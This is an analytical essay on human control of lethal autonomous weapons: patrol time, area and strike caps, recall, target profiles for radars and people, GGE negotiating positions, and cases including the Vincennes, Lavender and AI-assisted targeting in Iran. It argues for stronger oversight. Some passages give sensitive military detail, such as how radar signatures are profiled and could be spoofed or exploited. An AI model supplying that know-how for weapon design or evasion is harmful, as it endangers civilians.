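Limits on time, area and number do not change when circumstances do. To stop an attack when circumstances change, an operator must be able to recall the weapon, or the weapon must deactivate itself under conditions that people set beforehand. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS called for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization, so a force could choose just one. With a recall, an operator can act on something the weapon cannot detect, such as an order from headquarters. Self-deactivation needs no radio link or attentive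 operator, but it can respond only to a timer or to something the weapon can measure.

### A patrol box of four square kilometres

Suppose a drone patrols a box two kilometres long and two kilometres wide. Every hour it comes across 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, or two in the whole box, and its software wrongly engages 2% of them. The expected number of wrongful engagements is:

area × civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour × hours × error rate

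For one hour this gives 4 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.04. For 24 hours it gives 0.96.

If the mistakes occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the expected number of mistakes. This chance is about 4% after one hour and 62% after 24. So a commander who would accept the risk of one hour can make a wrongful strike more likely than not by leaving the same drone in the same place for a day.

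In this calculation, time and area are interchangeable. Six hours over the whole four-square-kilometre box produce 0.24 expected wrongful engagements, and so do 24 hours over one square kilometre. In practice the shorter patrol is usually safer, because staff can inspect the whole box shortly before launch but cannot inspect traffic that will arrive the next day.

The calculation also holds only if traffic stays constant, which becomes less likely the longer the patrol lasts. Suppose that after six hours a nearby bridge closes and drivers detour through the box, raising traffic tenfold. The drone then averages 0.4 wrongful engagements an hour. Over the remaining 18 hours, that adds 7.2 to the 0.24 from the first six. A commander who allowed 24 hours would have expected about one wrongful engagement, but the drone would make about seven. A six-hour limit would have ended the patrol before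 the detour began.

### What a cap changes

Now suppose the commander allows the drone only one engagement. If no enemy vehicles enter the box, the chance of a wrongful engagement within 24 hours is still 62%, because the cap takes effect only after the first strike. The cap prevents further mistakes, which lowers the expected number of wrongful engagements from 0.96 to 0.62.

The cap works better when real targets are present. If nine in ten of the drone's engagements would be correct, the chance that its single engagement hits a civilian vehicle falls to about 10%. With a cap of three, the chance of hitting at least one is about 27%. A cap therefore protects civilians least when the intelligence was wrong and the box contains no enemy vehicles.

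Caps are most useful against mistakes that come in clusters. Software that mistakes one aid lorry for a military vehicle will probably misidentify the rest of the convoy. Suppose the drone still averages 0.96 wrongful engagements a day, but all of them involve convoys of ten lorries. Such a convoy then passes about once every ten days. The chance of any mistake on a given day is 9%, but when one happens, the drone destroys all ten lorries without a cap and only one with a cap of one.

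However, a cap on the number of strikes doesn't limit how many people each strike kills, which the commander has to weigh. Even a single permitted strike could hit a tank beside a bus carrying thirty passengers.

Norway proposed in Geneva to require a new authorization after a certain number of strikes, which would make a cap more valuable. An operator who must examine pictures of the first wreck before the drone may continue could discover the mistake about the lorries. But if the operator approves another batch of strikes without looking at the pictures, the approval is nominal and the cap only interrupts the patrol.

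### A ceasefire after launch

In the United States' example, the two sides agree on a ceasefire after the drone is launched. Everything the commander assumed about the target may still be true. The tanks may still be enemy tanks, in the expected place, with no civilians nearby. But the ceasefire makes the attack unintended, and no sensor on the drone could detect that agreement.

The Pentagon's rule that a weapon must finish within the intended time does not stop a drone from operating after a ceasefire if that time has not run out. If the commander allows 24 hours and the ceasefire begins after three, the drone can continue for another 21 without exceeding its limit. With a one-hour limit, it could outlast the ceasefire by an hour at most.

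A recall could reduce this to minutes if the radio link works. To guard against a broken link, engineers could make the drone's permission expire unless an operator renews it, say every ten minutes. Once operators learned of a ceasefire and stopped renewing the permission, it would expire within ten minutes. China told the Geneva experts that some small autonomous weapons already have a similar feature and deactivate automatically when they lose their connection, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 1 September.

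The drawback of requiring renewal is that an enemy can end the patrol by jamming the signal. Drone makers in Ukraine have automated the last part of the flight so that jamming won't stop the drone. A commander who turns off the renewal requirement for the same reason has only the timer left to end the patrol, and so needs a shorter one.

A recall also requires an attentive operator, and operators tire of watching. Partly for this reason, Boulanin and colleagues want limits on a weapon's speed, duration and area even where an operator can intervene.

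### How kill boxes compare

Armed forces already limit some permissions to attack by area and time. A kill box is a block of ground, with the airspace above it, where aircraft may attack without coordinating each strike with the headquarters that set it up. Some kill boxes also allow artillery fire. Headquarters can open a box for a set period and close it when, for example, friendly troops approach. In the 1991 Gulf War, American planners divided the desert in and around Kuwait into boxes about 30 miles on each side and sent aircraft to hunt for Iraqi vehicles in them.

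Kill boxes save time on coordination while keeping a force's own aircraft, artillery and troops from interfering with each other. Headquarters settles in advance whether its own forces are in the way, but aircrews must still follow the rules of engagement and identify each vehicle as the enemy's before attacking it. In the patrol box, software makes that identification. Kill boxes are therefore a good precedent for limiting an authorization by area and time, and for withdrawing it at short notice, but a poor one for attacking vehicles that no person has identified.

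Kill boxes are also much larger than the patrol box. American forces build them from a worldwide grid whose smallest standard cell measures five minutes of latitude by five of longitude. At Baghdad's latitude, such a cell covers about 72 square kilometres, 18 times the area of the patrol box. With the same traffic and error rate, drones searching it would have a 51% chance of at least one wrongful engagement in the first hour. An area that suits pilots who check each target themselves can therefore be far too large when software does the checking.

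### Are the limits duties or options?

The Geneva experts' 2023 report said that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. States then argued at length over whether armed forces must set such limits or merely may. In 2026, the chair described the new paragraph on these limits as essentially the 2023 language with some clarification, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*.

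On 1 September, the ICRC told delegates that autonomous weapons require all the listed measures, although the details will vary. It added that the draft already asked for little, since parts of it required only that users *can* limit a weapon's effects. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional. Sri Lanka wanted fixed minimum requirements, saying that armed forces could easily cite the operational context to lower control.

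Canada replied that the measures were not existing obligations and did not all have to apply together, and Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Israel called them practical tools and proposed adding "where appropriate". China found the references to duration and geographical scope too limiting and wanted to keep only the reference to types of targets. Denmark welcomed the removal of the cap on engagements. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, after the group adopted its report, Russia said states should decide on the specific forms of control themselves.

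The United States agreed with parts of both positions. It considered "can" too weak, because an attacker does not comply with the law merely by being able to limit a weapon's effects. But it opposed requiring that people be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", since the law sets no abstract time limits. It proposed instead that forces deactivate a weapon, to the extent feasible, once it no longer serves the military purpose for which they activated it. An existing treaty rule on mines works this way. The proposal could be stricter than a deadline if the purpose is narrow, such as stopping one tank formation from reaching a bridge, but a broad purpose, such as destroying enemy armour, may allow a weapon to stay active for as long as the war lasts.

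Canada and Australia are right that some limits make no sense for some weapons. A cap of ten engagements on a ship's missile defences would let the eleventh missile through. But that doesn't justify letting drones patrol a town without a cap. States could require commanders either to set each kind of limit or to record why a particular weapon doesn't need it. Governments could accept this duty without agreeing on any numbers.

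### Why no agreed thresholds exist

The ICRC noted that the Geneva measures specify no maximum area or duration. Boulanin and colleagues explain that the permissible limits depend on factors such as the weapon and where forces use it. The patrol box shows how strongly the limits depend on location, because only the traffic changes in the table while the area and error rate stay the same.

| Civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour | Expected wrongful engagements per hour | Time until the chance of at least one reaches 5% |
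|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0004 | about 5 days |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 77 minutes |
| 50 | 4 | 46 seconds |

A treaty limit of one hour would be needlessly strict in the emptiest of these places and would allow about four wrongful strikes in the busiest. An enemy who knew the limit could also hide until the hour had passed.

States could try to agree on an acceptable risk instead, such as the 5% in the table, and let commanders work out the hours. However, the acceptable risk depends on what the attack is meant to achieve, and Boulanin and colleagues argue that nobody can express the relationship between civilian harm and military advantage as a fixed number. The estimates are also uncertain. If the software wrongly engages 4% of civilian vehicles instead of 2%, the 77 minutes shrink to 38. Commanders can still use the calculation to reject patrols that are plainly too long, but it cannot prove that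 a shorter patrol is lawful.

### Events that should end an authorization early

A patrol may become unjustified long before its time runs out. Before launch, the commander can list the events that would end the authorization and decide who, or which sensor, is to watch for each of them. For the drones in the valley, the list might include the following:

- The two sides agree on a ceasefire, the enemy unit surrenders, or senior commanders change the rules of engagement.
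- The reason for the attack disappears, for instance because the tanks have left or other forces have destroyed them.
- Friendly troops, medical teams or aid workers enter the area or announce that they will.
- More civilians appear than the commander assumed.
- The drone hits something it should not have hit, or nobody can establish what it hit.
- The drone loses its navigation, or stays out of contact for longer than the commander allowed.

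Some of these events need a numerical trigger. In the patrol box, the commander expected two civilian vehicles an hour. If that estimate is right and vehicles arrive independently, eight or more will appear in only about one hour in 900, so a count of eight is strong evidence that the estimate is wrong. A trigger of five would detect a change in traffic sooner, but it would also end the patrol about once every 19 hours even if traffic had not changed.

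When an authorization ends, somebody must use the current facts to decide whether to give a new one. The drone must not be able to extend its own authorization, which is harder to guarantee if it keeps learning in the field. If the drone proposes an extension and an operator only has to confirm it, the operator needs to see what has changed since launch, including civilian traffic and the results of earlier strikes.

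## Does it matter whether the target is an object or a person?

Limits on time, area and number restrict a weapon's search, while its target profile determines what it strikes. A commander who approves the search in advance needs the profile to remain a good guide to what forces may lawfully attack. A profile used to target people can become inaccurate within seconds, whereas one for some objects can stay accurate for hours.

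### How a weapon recognizes an enemy radar

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) explains that a weapon with a target profile attacks the source of a certain pattern of sensor data. People must therefore work out beforehand what besides the intended target might produce that pattern.

Enemy radars suit this method because a radar has to transmit to work. It sends out short pulses of radio waves and times their echoes. A weapon that attacks radars, such as the Harpy, carries a receiver. Such receivers can measure the frequency of the pulses, how long each one lasts, the gap between them and how often the beam sweeps past. Software compares the measurements with stored values for enemy radars, and a close enough match triggers the strike.

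The enemy can't change all of these values freely, because they depend on the radar's job. Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometres a second, and in a simple design the radar must wait for its most distant echo before it sends the next pulse. With a gap of one thousandth of a second, its range is:

300,000 × 0.001 ÷ 2 = 150 kilometres

The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. A radar that covers the sky out to 300 kilometres needs a gap twice as long.

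One measurement is rarely enough to identify a military target. Suppose the enemy's radar transmits at 3.05 gigahertz. Many merchant ships carry navigation radars at about that frequency, so a profile based on frequency alone would match them too. If the enemy's pulses last 20 millionths of a second, engineers can add pulse length to the profile to exclude conventional ship radars, which send much shorter pulses. But some newer ship radars send longer ones, so testers have to try the profile on civilian radars as well as enemy ones. Article 36 gives a similar example of a weapon that homes in on hot vehicle engines. Testers who try it only on armoured vehicles cannot honestly tell a commander that it will attack nothing else.

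Engineers can narrow the profile to avoid such mistakes, but then the weapon may fail to attack a real enemy radar whose crew has changed its settings.

A good target profile for a radar triggers the strike on the same transmission that helps the enemy fight. Few other profiles have this advantage. If the crew switches the radar off, a weapon that relies only on the signal has nothing to attack. Detecting the signal just before the strike therefore reconfirms much of the commander's reason for authorizing it. The same is true of an incoming missile, because the speed and course that identify it also make it dangerous. But the weapon can't tell from a radar's signal who lives beside it, and a decoy transmitter can imitate that signal.

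### Military by nature, or only for now

Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Purpose" means intended future use. The examples in the table come from the ICRC.

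| Source of military status | Example | What could end that status before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | A military radar | The attacker's own side captures it |
| Use | A hotel that temporarily houses troops | The troops move out |
| Location | A hill | The fighting moves elsewhere |
| Purpose | A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross | The enemy changes its plans |

Even military equipment can stop being a lawful target, as when a tank ends up in a museum. But this happens less often than a hotel ceasing to be a lawful target because troops have left, and staff can more easily find out about it before launch.

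ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to purely civilian service before the strike. Like the lorry that switches from ammunition to vegetables, the bus would still match its target profile. An object's purpose is even harder to put into a profile, because it depends on what the enemy intends to do with it.

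Military equipment is also easier to tell apart from civilian objects. The ICRC considers a merchant ship unlikely to trigger a weapon that recognizes the sonar signature of a type of enemy submarine. But a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. When in doubt, attackers must presume that objects normally used for civilian purposes are civilian. An engineer who includes such trucks in a target profile reverses that presumption for every truck of that kind the weapon detects.

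Engineers could add a second profile for things the weapon must not attack, so that it holds fire when it detects, say, a red cross. Article 36 objects that civilians would then have to identify themselves as civilians, although the law presumes that they are. This is a good reason not to treat a missing emblem as permission to strike, but a weaker reason to leave the safeguard out, since a weapon that already has a narrow profile can only become safer by also avoiding ambulances.

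### What a profile of a person must settle in advance

Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) lists features that software could use to recognize people, including weight, heat-shape, movement and biometrics. None of these features determines whether a soldier may lawfully shoot someone. The people who write the weapon's target profile would have to connect such measurements to several legal categories before anyone knew who would trigger the weapon.

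Targeting people requires deciding who counts as a combatant. In a war between states, uniforms help, but many armed groups don't wear them. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that the law then allows attacks on members with a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role in the fighting. Someone carrying a rifle does not necessarily have such a role.

Other civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft counts as direct participation if it is meant to help the enemy but not if it is for personal gain, even though a camera might record the same movements in both cases.

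States do not agree on a single sign of surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat a white flag as an offer to surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. In sensor data, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may also look much like one about to shoulder a rifle and fire.

Wounded soldiers who can no longer defend themselves are protected too. They may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain or move towards the enemy in search of medical help. Posture and movement alone don't show that someone is wounded, since a healthy sniper also lies still and a healthy attacker also moves forward. Austria's disarmament director, Thomas Hajnoczi, argued at the 2020 seminar in Brazil, whose proceedings FUNAG published, that assessing whether someone is out of the fight requires human judgment.

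The law also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that forces could violate this rule if they used large numbers of weapons that cannot recognize when people have surrendered or been incapacitated, because the weapons would keep striking them.

Better software may weaken part of this case, since a system that watches several cameras at once might notice raised hands that a frightened soldier misses at night. But relying on such software does not fit well with the American defence of advance judgment, in which people make the legal judgments and give the weapon only a simple task. A weapon that decides whether a crawling man is surrendering, wounded or attacking is itself making the difficult part of the judgment.

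### Signature strikes

In its signature strikes, the United States has already used patterns of behaviour to select people for attack. Drone crews targeted groups of men whose behaviour or other characteristics seemed to fit terrorist activity, without knowing who they were. People intervened before and during every use of force, as Article 36 points out, so the strikes are a precedent for choosing targets this way, but not for autonomous weapons.

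In *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller examined the reported signatures. Some, such as handling explosives for al-Qaeda, could justify an attack under the law of war, but being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity could not. The legal problem was therefore the choice of signatures, not attacking people whose names are unknown, which soldiers have always had to do. A uniform is a kind of signature too, but armies adopt uniforms partly so that others can tell soldiers from civilians.

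Even when most fighters match a signature, most of the men who match it can be civilians. Suppose 1,000 men live in a district and 50 of them are fighters. If 90% of the fighters and 10% of the other men travel armed and in groups, that pattern fits 45 fighters and 95 civilians, so about two in three of the men selected are civilians. To reduce that share to one in twenty, the pattern would have to fit no more than about 0.25% of civilians, which would be hard to achieve in places where many civilians carry rifles for protection.

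The crews who watched the men could correct such mistakes only if they had evidence beyond the pattern. If an analyst sees armed men in a truck and the approved signature is armed men in a truck, looking again adds little. Approving each target individually cannot make up for a bad criterion if the approver applies the same criterion. The same difficulty later arose with Lavender, Israeli software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants.

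Article 36 also cites reports that American officials evaluating drone strikes could assume men of military age were combatants. It asks why officials would not accept age and sex in a target profile if they accept them as enough to classify the dead.

### The ICRC's two proposals

The ICRC wants any future treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The text it proposed in August 2026 covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any other weapon whose target profile represents people. An army could not avoid the ban by describing its target as a rifle if the rifle served to identify the person carrying it.

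Its other proposal would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. Earlier Geneva drafts, including the one from December 2025, contained this restriction, but according to the ICRC the July 2026 draft report did not. A United Nations transcript shows that the ICRC asked the experts to restore it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that before the March session some participants also asked for a ban on targeting people.

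The ICRC's main precedent for treating human targets differently from objects is the landmine. In Article 36's illustration, a typical anti-personnel mine explodes under more than 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150. Most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 but left anti-vehicle mines legal. States have also prohibited blinding laser weapons while allowing lasers against equipment, and they did so before any army had used blinding lasers in battle. The ICRC hopes for a similarly early ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since armed forces today typically use autonomous weapons against objects. Disputed reports of drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya suggest there may not be much time to adopt one.

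The ICRC also fears that such weapons would spread to police forces and criminals. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch likewise expects states to use autonomous weapons in law enforcement. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort against a particular threat, so they have far less scope to target people by a general profile than the law of war allows.

Under both proposals, the drones in the valley could still search for tanks, but they could not hunt a crew that had escaped from a burning tank. Nor could they search for supply lorries, even if the commander knew that the enemy was using lorries to carry ammunition. Forces could still attack the crew and the lorries with other weapons, but somebody would have to select those particular targets. A person would therefore judge individually the targets whose status is hardest to predict. The military drawback is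 that an army that depends on ordinary lorries could move its supplies with less fear of autonomous attack.

### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised a different objection in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He argued that a person should deliberate before taking a life, and that leaving the decision to a machine treats the victim as less than human. The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to an automated process. He argued that the decision has to rest with someone who can understand what it means to end a life.

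On this view, the killing wrongs the victim even if the victim is an enemy soldier and the machine makes no mistake, because nobody considered that person or could have shown them mercy. Article 36 quotes a passage that describes such people as "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Even a perfect list of rules would not provide the human attention that Heyns and Asaro think a victim is owed, so the argument does not depend on whether people can codify moral judgment.

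One objection to treating objects and people differently is that attacks on objects also kill people. If an autonomous weapon sinks a warship with a crew of 200, nobody has considered any of them individually. Article 36 answers that objecting to profiles of people is not the same as objecting to every death a weapon causes. A ship profile is used to select ships, and the sailors die because they are aboard, whereas a profile of people marks human beings as the things to destroy. The distinction is real, but it may matter little to the sailor. Anyone who defends it by appealing to what each victim is owed has to explain why the sailor is owed less than a soldier on foot.

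Objects may also contain civilians. A bus weighs more than 150 kilograms, so it can set off an anti-vehicle mine even though the mine's target profile does not include people. A military troop carrier may be taking civilians to safety. A ban on targeting people would protect none of these passengers. The restriction to military objectives by nature would keep autonomous weapons from deliberately targeting buses, but the troop carrier would still be a permitted type of target. For this reason, the ICRC also wants to restrict the weapons to situations where civilians are absent, and Article 36 warns that a ban on targeting people would not be enough alone.

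The most difficult reply comes from the law of war. Soldiers may generally attack enemy soldiers, even those asleep or retreating, because of their status, without weighing what each has done or how dangerous each is. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* calls this "categorical killing" and contrasts it with the duty in human rights law to judge the use of force against each individual. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider each person inside. If that is lawful, the law does not require the individual attention that Heyns and Asaro demand.

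The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and Article 36 stresses that the people who decide on an attack can choose to spare someone who fits the description. A rifleman who sees a terrified conscript can hold fire, and must do so if the conscript surrenders. A gunner shelling a trench has little chance to do either. Much of ordinary warfare therefore already falls short of the standard set out in the dignity argument. This makes the argument stronger as a moral case for changing the law than as an account of current law.

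### Differences of degree and of kind

Suppose an army fences off a strip of desert, removes every civilian and sets autonomous weapons to fire at anyone who enters. If the fence keeps civilians out, the weapons are unlikely to hit them, perhaps less likely than weapons that target vehicles near a town. The danger to civilians therefore differs only in degree between weapons that target people and weapons that target objects. It depends on how well the target profile separates lawful targets from everything else, how long those targets remain lawful and who is nearby.

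Even in a fenced area cleared of civilians, an enemy soldier can surrender or fall wounded, and attacking that soldier is then unlawful. An unattended radar or an incoming missile cannot surrender and has no life to protect. Governments can accept this reason for banning autonomous weapons that target people even if they reject the dignity argument. To answer it, a defender of these weapons would have to show that they reliably recognize surrender and wounds in combat, including signs that nobody described to the engineers.

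For those who accept the dignity argument, the way a weapon selects its victims is a second difference in kind. They think it wrong to sort human beings by sensor data, so they will see a difference between killing a soldier on foot and killing a sailor below deck even if both deaths are lawful, while someone who cares only about who dies, and how many, will see no such difference.

Crewed vehicles fall between objects and people. A tank is military by nature, but its crew can surrender by stopping, opening the hatches and climbing out. A target profile based on the tank's shape would still match after they had done so. Engineers could program the drones in the valley to spare a stationary tank with people standing beside it. An enemy crew might then escape attack by pretending to surrender, so the commander would have to decide before launch whether to accept that risk.

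## How have advance rules and individual approvals failed in practice?

If a rule makes drones spare any stationary tank with people beside it, every enemy crew that learns of the rule can exploit it until someone changes it. An operator who misjudges one tank, perhaps because of tiredness, may still be right about the next.

Suppose 1,000 civilian vehicles drive through an area, and 20 of them are lorries of a model that an advance rule mistakes for a military vehicle. The weapon will hit all 20 unless somebody intervenes. Operators who approve each strike but misjudge a random 2% of vehicles will also hit about 20. If investigators examine the first wreck and correct the rule, they save the other 19 lorries. Examining an operator's random mistake helps them much less to predict the next one. A bad rule is therefore easier to correct than random mistakes, but only if somebody checks the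 results.

When operators simply accept a machine's proposals, their decisions are no longer independent. If the machine proposes the same model of lorry 20 times, they approve it every time, and the log records 20 separate human decisions.

### How a captain sets the rules for automatic fire

Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides the ship's own missiles towards them. According to CNAS, Aegis has an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle, and crews can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

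Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018) how crews prepare this mode by writing doctrine statements, which are if-then rules about tracks, the system's running records of individual objects in the air. Each statement lists conditions, such as speed, altitude, distance, heading and the reply to an electronic identification signal, and an action for the system to take when a track meets them all. In some settings, the system prepares an engagement and waits for a person. In the most permissive setting, Auto-Special, the ship fires unless somebody stops it.

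For example, a captain might permit automatic fire at anything that flies towards the ship below 500 feet and faster than 500 knots without sending a friendly identification reply. This rule would exclude an airliner cruising at 35,000 feet but cover an anti-ship missile skimming the waves. If radar detects the missile 15 nautical miles away, the crew has 90 seconds before it hits if it flies at 600 knots, or 30 seconds if it flies at 1,800 knots.

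Crews can write and test statements before they need them, but the captain decides which to activate. The captain makes this judgment in advance, knowing the ship's position, the day's air traffic and the expected threat. The crew then watches the tracks and can block all launches with a switch. "Doctrine" here is therefore much narrower than a military service's standing guidance, and a captain can change it within minutes.

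A small change to a statement can be disastrous. Suppose intelligence staff warn of missiles that dive from high altitude, so the captain removes the altitude condition and lowers the minimum speed to 400 knots. The statement now covers airliners flying towards the ship, and the system will treat them as targets once they come within range. Officers can find this mistake before anyone dies by running the new statement against a recording of the previous day's traffic, but no such test can reveal in advance the mistakes an exhausted operator will make. Supervision also doesn't always catch a bad automatic classification in time, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed.

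### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers decided to engage this particular aircraft while the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship did not fire the missiles automatically under a doctrine statement.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the decision from the ship's recorded data. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. One operator linked it to an identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably after picking up a signal from another aircraft. Crew members then reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship, although the Aegis recordings showed it climbing steadily. It did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Rogers had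 about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. They thought stress might have led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. CNAS similarly attributes the shootdown to the commanders' cognitive overload and suggests that better automation for combining and processing data might have prevented it.

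Rogers's approval was more than nominal, since he weighed the case and had the authority to hold fire, but some of what his crew told him was false. A doctrine statement that required a low or descending track would not have matched the climbing airliner. But that condition is easy to choose with hindsight, and a captain who feared an F-14 attack might have written a looser one. The commander of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, also saw the aircraft on radar and judged it was not a threat, so a person could reach the right answer in the time available. The *Vincennes* had accurate data that could have helped Rogers do so.

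### More time and more sources

Extra time does not always prevent such mistakes. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, according to Lawfare. Crews had followed the driver's car for about eight hours. An Air Force inspector general later blamed confirmation bias, among other errors. The crews had believed from the start that the driver was preparing an attack, and they interpreted his ordinary errands as part of that preparation.

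Extra sources do not always help either. Ramos, the Ranger platoon leader whose soldiers fired on the wrong location in 2009, had radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team that all agreed. If three sources are each wrong one time in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together once in 1,000 cases. If they share a mistaken expectation, they could all be wrong as often as once in ten. Soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is closing in may be more likely to see an enemy in whatever moves. Ramos does not say that this happened on the ridge, but it would explain how three reports could mislead a leader.

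Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Individual judgment did not prevent the mistake, but it made it clear who had decided.

Such mistakes are common. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces, and that people made most of those errors. This is strong evidence that human approval is not a reliable safeguard. The analysis did not test advance rules on the same cases, so it doesn't show that they would have done better.

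### What Lavender's rules had already decided

Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza combined advance rules with individual approvals. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The system is designed to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, as potential targets. The officers said the army relied on it almost completely during the first weeks of the war.

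The system learned from data about known militants, but the data also included some civil defence workers, according to Fortune (2024). It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100, based on how many of the militants' characteristics they shared. At one point, the resulting list included as many as 37,000 people.

According to the investigation, the army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred people by hand and found that Lavender had classified 90% of them correctly. If the same error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. After the approval, officers did not have to examine closely why Lavender had selected a person or look at the raw intelligence. One source, quoted by Longreads (2024), usually spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the person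 was male.

At that pace, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or a little over five working weeks. If the officer spent half an hour on each name, the same list would take about nine years.

The table separates what the army had decided in advance from what it left to the approving officer, based on the sources' account.

| Question | Decided in advance | Left to the officer |
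|---|---|---|
| Who is a suspected militant? | The training data, the scoring method and the score needed for a place on the list | Whether the person was male |
| What error rate is acceptable? | About 10%, once staff had checked the sample | Nothing |
| How many civilians may die? | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders | Whether the estimate for this strike was within the allowance |
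| Where should the strike happen? | Often at the family home, where targets were easier to find | Whether to authorize this particular strike |

The check on the target's sex could remove a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man. An officer could in theory reject a name for other reasons, but an officer who checks only whether the target is male cannot tell that he is a civil defence worker.

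The allowance for civilian deaths made such mistakes deadlier. If the system wrongly marked a civilian as a militant and the officer expected 20 other people to die, the strike could kill 21 civilians and still comply with the policy. An allowance that covers a whole rank of militants settles much of the proportionality judgment in advance, and an officer who only compares an estimate with the allowance is not judging whether the particular attack is proportionate.

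The score required to be on the list could also change. One source told Abraham that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when they had too few targets. A lower threshold would add people who shared fewer characteristics with militants, so the 90% found in the sample may no longer have applied. The officers approving individual names could not have corrected for this in 20 seconds.

The Israeli army disputes this account. It said that the data were only advisory and that people still made the key targeting decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Its statement described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people whom forces could attack. The army also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. It did not deny that Lavender exists, according to Nover in *Israel's lethal AI*.

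Abraham's sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims. But their account contradicts the army's less than it seems to, because the army described what its directives require and the sources described what officers did. Officers under pressure for more targets may skip the independent checks that a directive requires. The army could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long each approval took, which files the officer opened and how many names officers rejected.

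If the sources are right, the approvals were a formality, and the important decisions were choosing the training data, accepting a 10% error rate and setting how many civilian deaths to allow. Punishing a careless officer would not have changed any of those decisions.

### AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States also used AI to help choose targets in Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, which began on 28 February. The Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. It can also propose which unit should attack a target and how.

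At the start of the Iran war, Maven included Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. Air Force Times reports that the combined system ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, though the average doesn't measure how long officers had for each approval, because many teams worked in parallel and had prepared some of the targets long before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that humans always make the final decision on targets, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*, but his statement doesn't show how much they considered before deciding.

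On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while classes were under way. Most reported death tolls exceed 150, and most of the dead were children. The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. A preliminary American military investigation found that officers at Central Command had worked out the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026).

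In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports how such a site would normally reach a missile crew, citing people familiar with American targeting. Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets compiled over decades, which military lawyers examine. Reviewers recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. The images of Minab showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings mentioned the school. But reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the list entry without comparing new images with old ones.

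The entry was an advance judgment that was sound when analysts made it but false by the time of the strike. The final review should have caught the error, but reviewers can't do that if they rely on the same outdated file. Every other old entry on the list carried the same risk. If just 1% of 13,000 targets had been as outdated, 130 strikes would have been based on false information.

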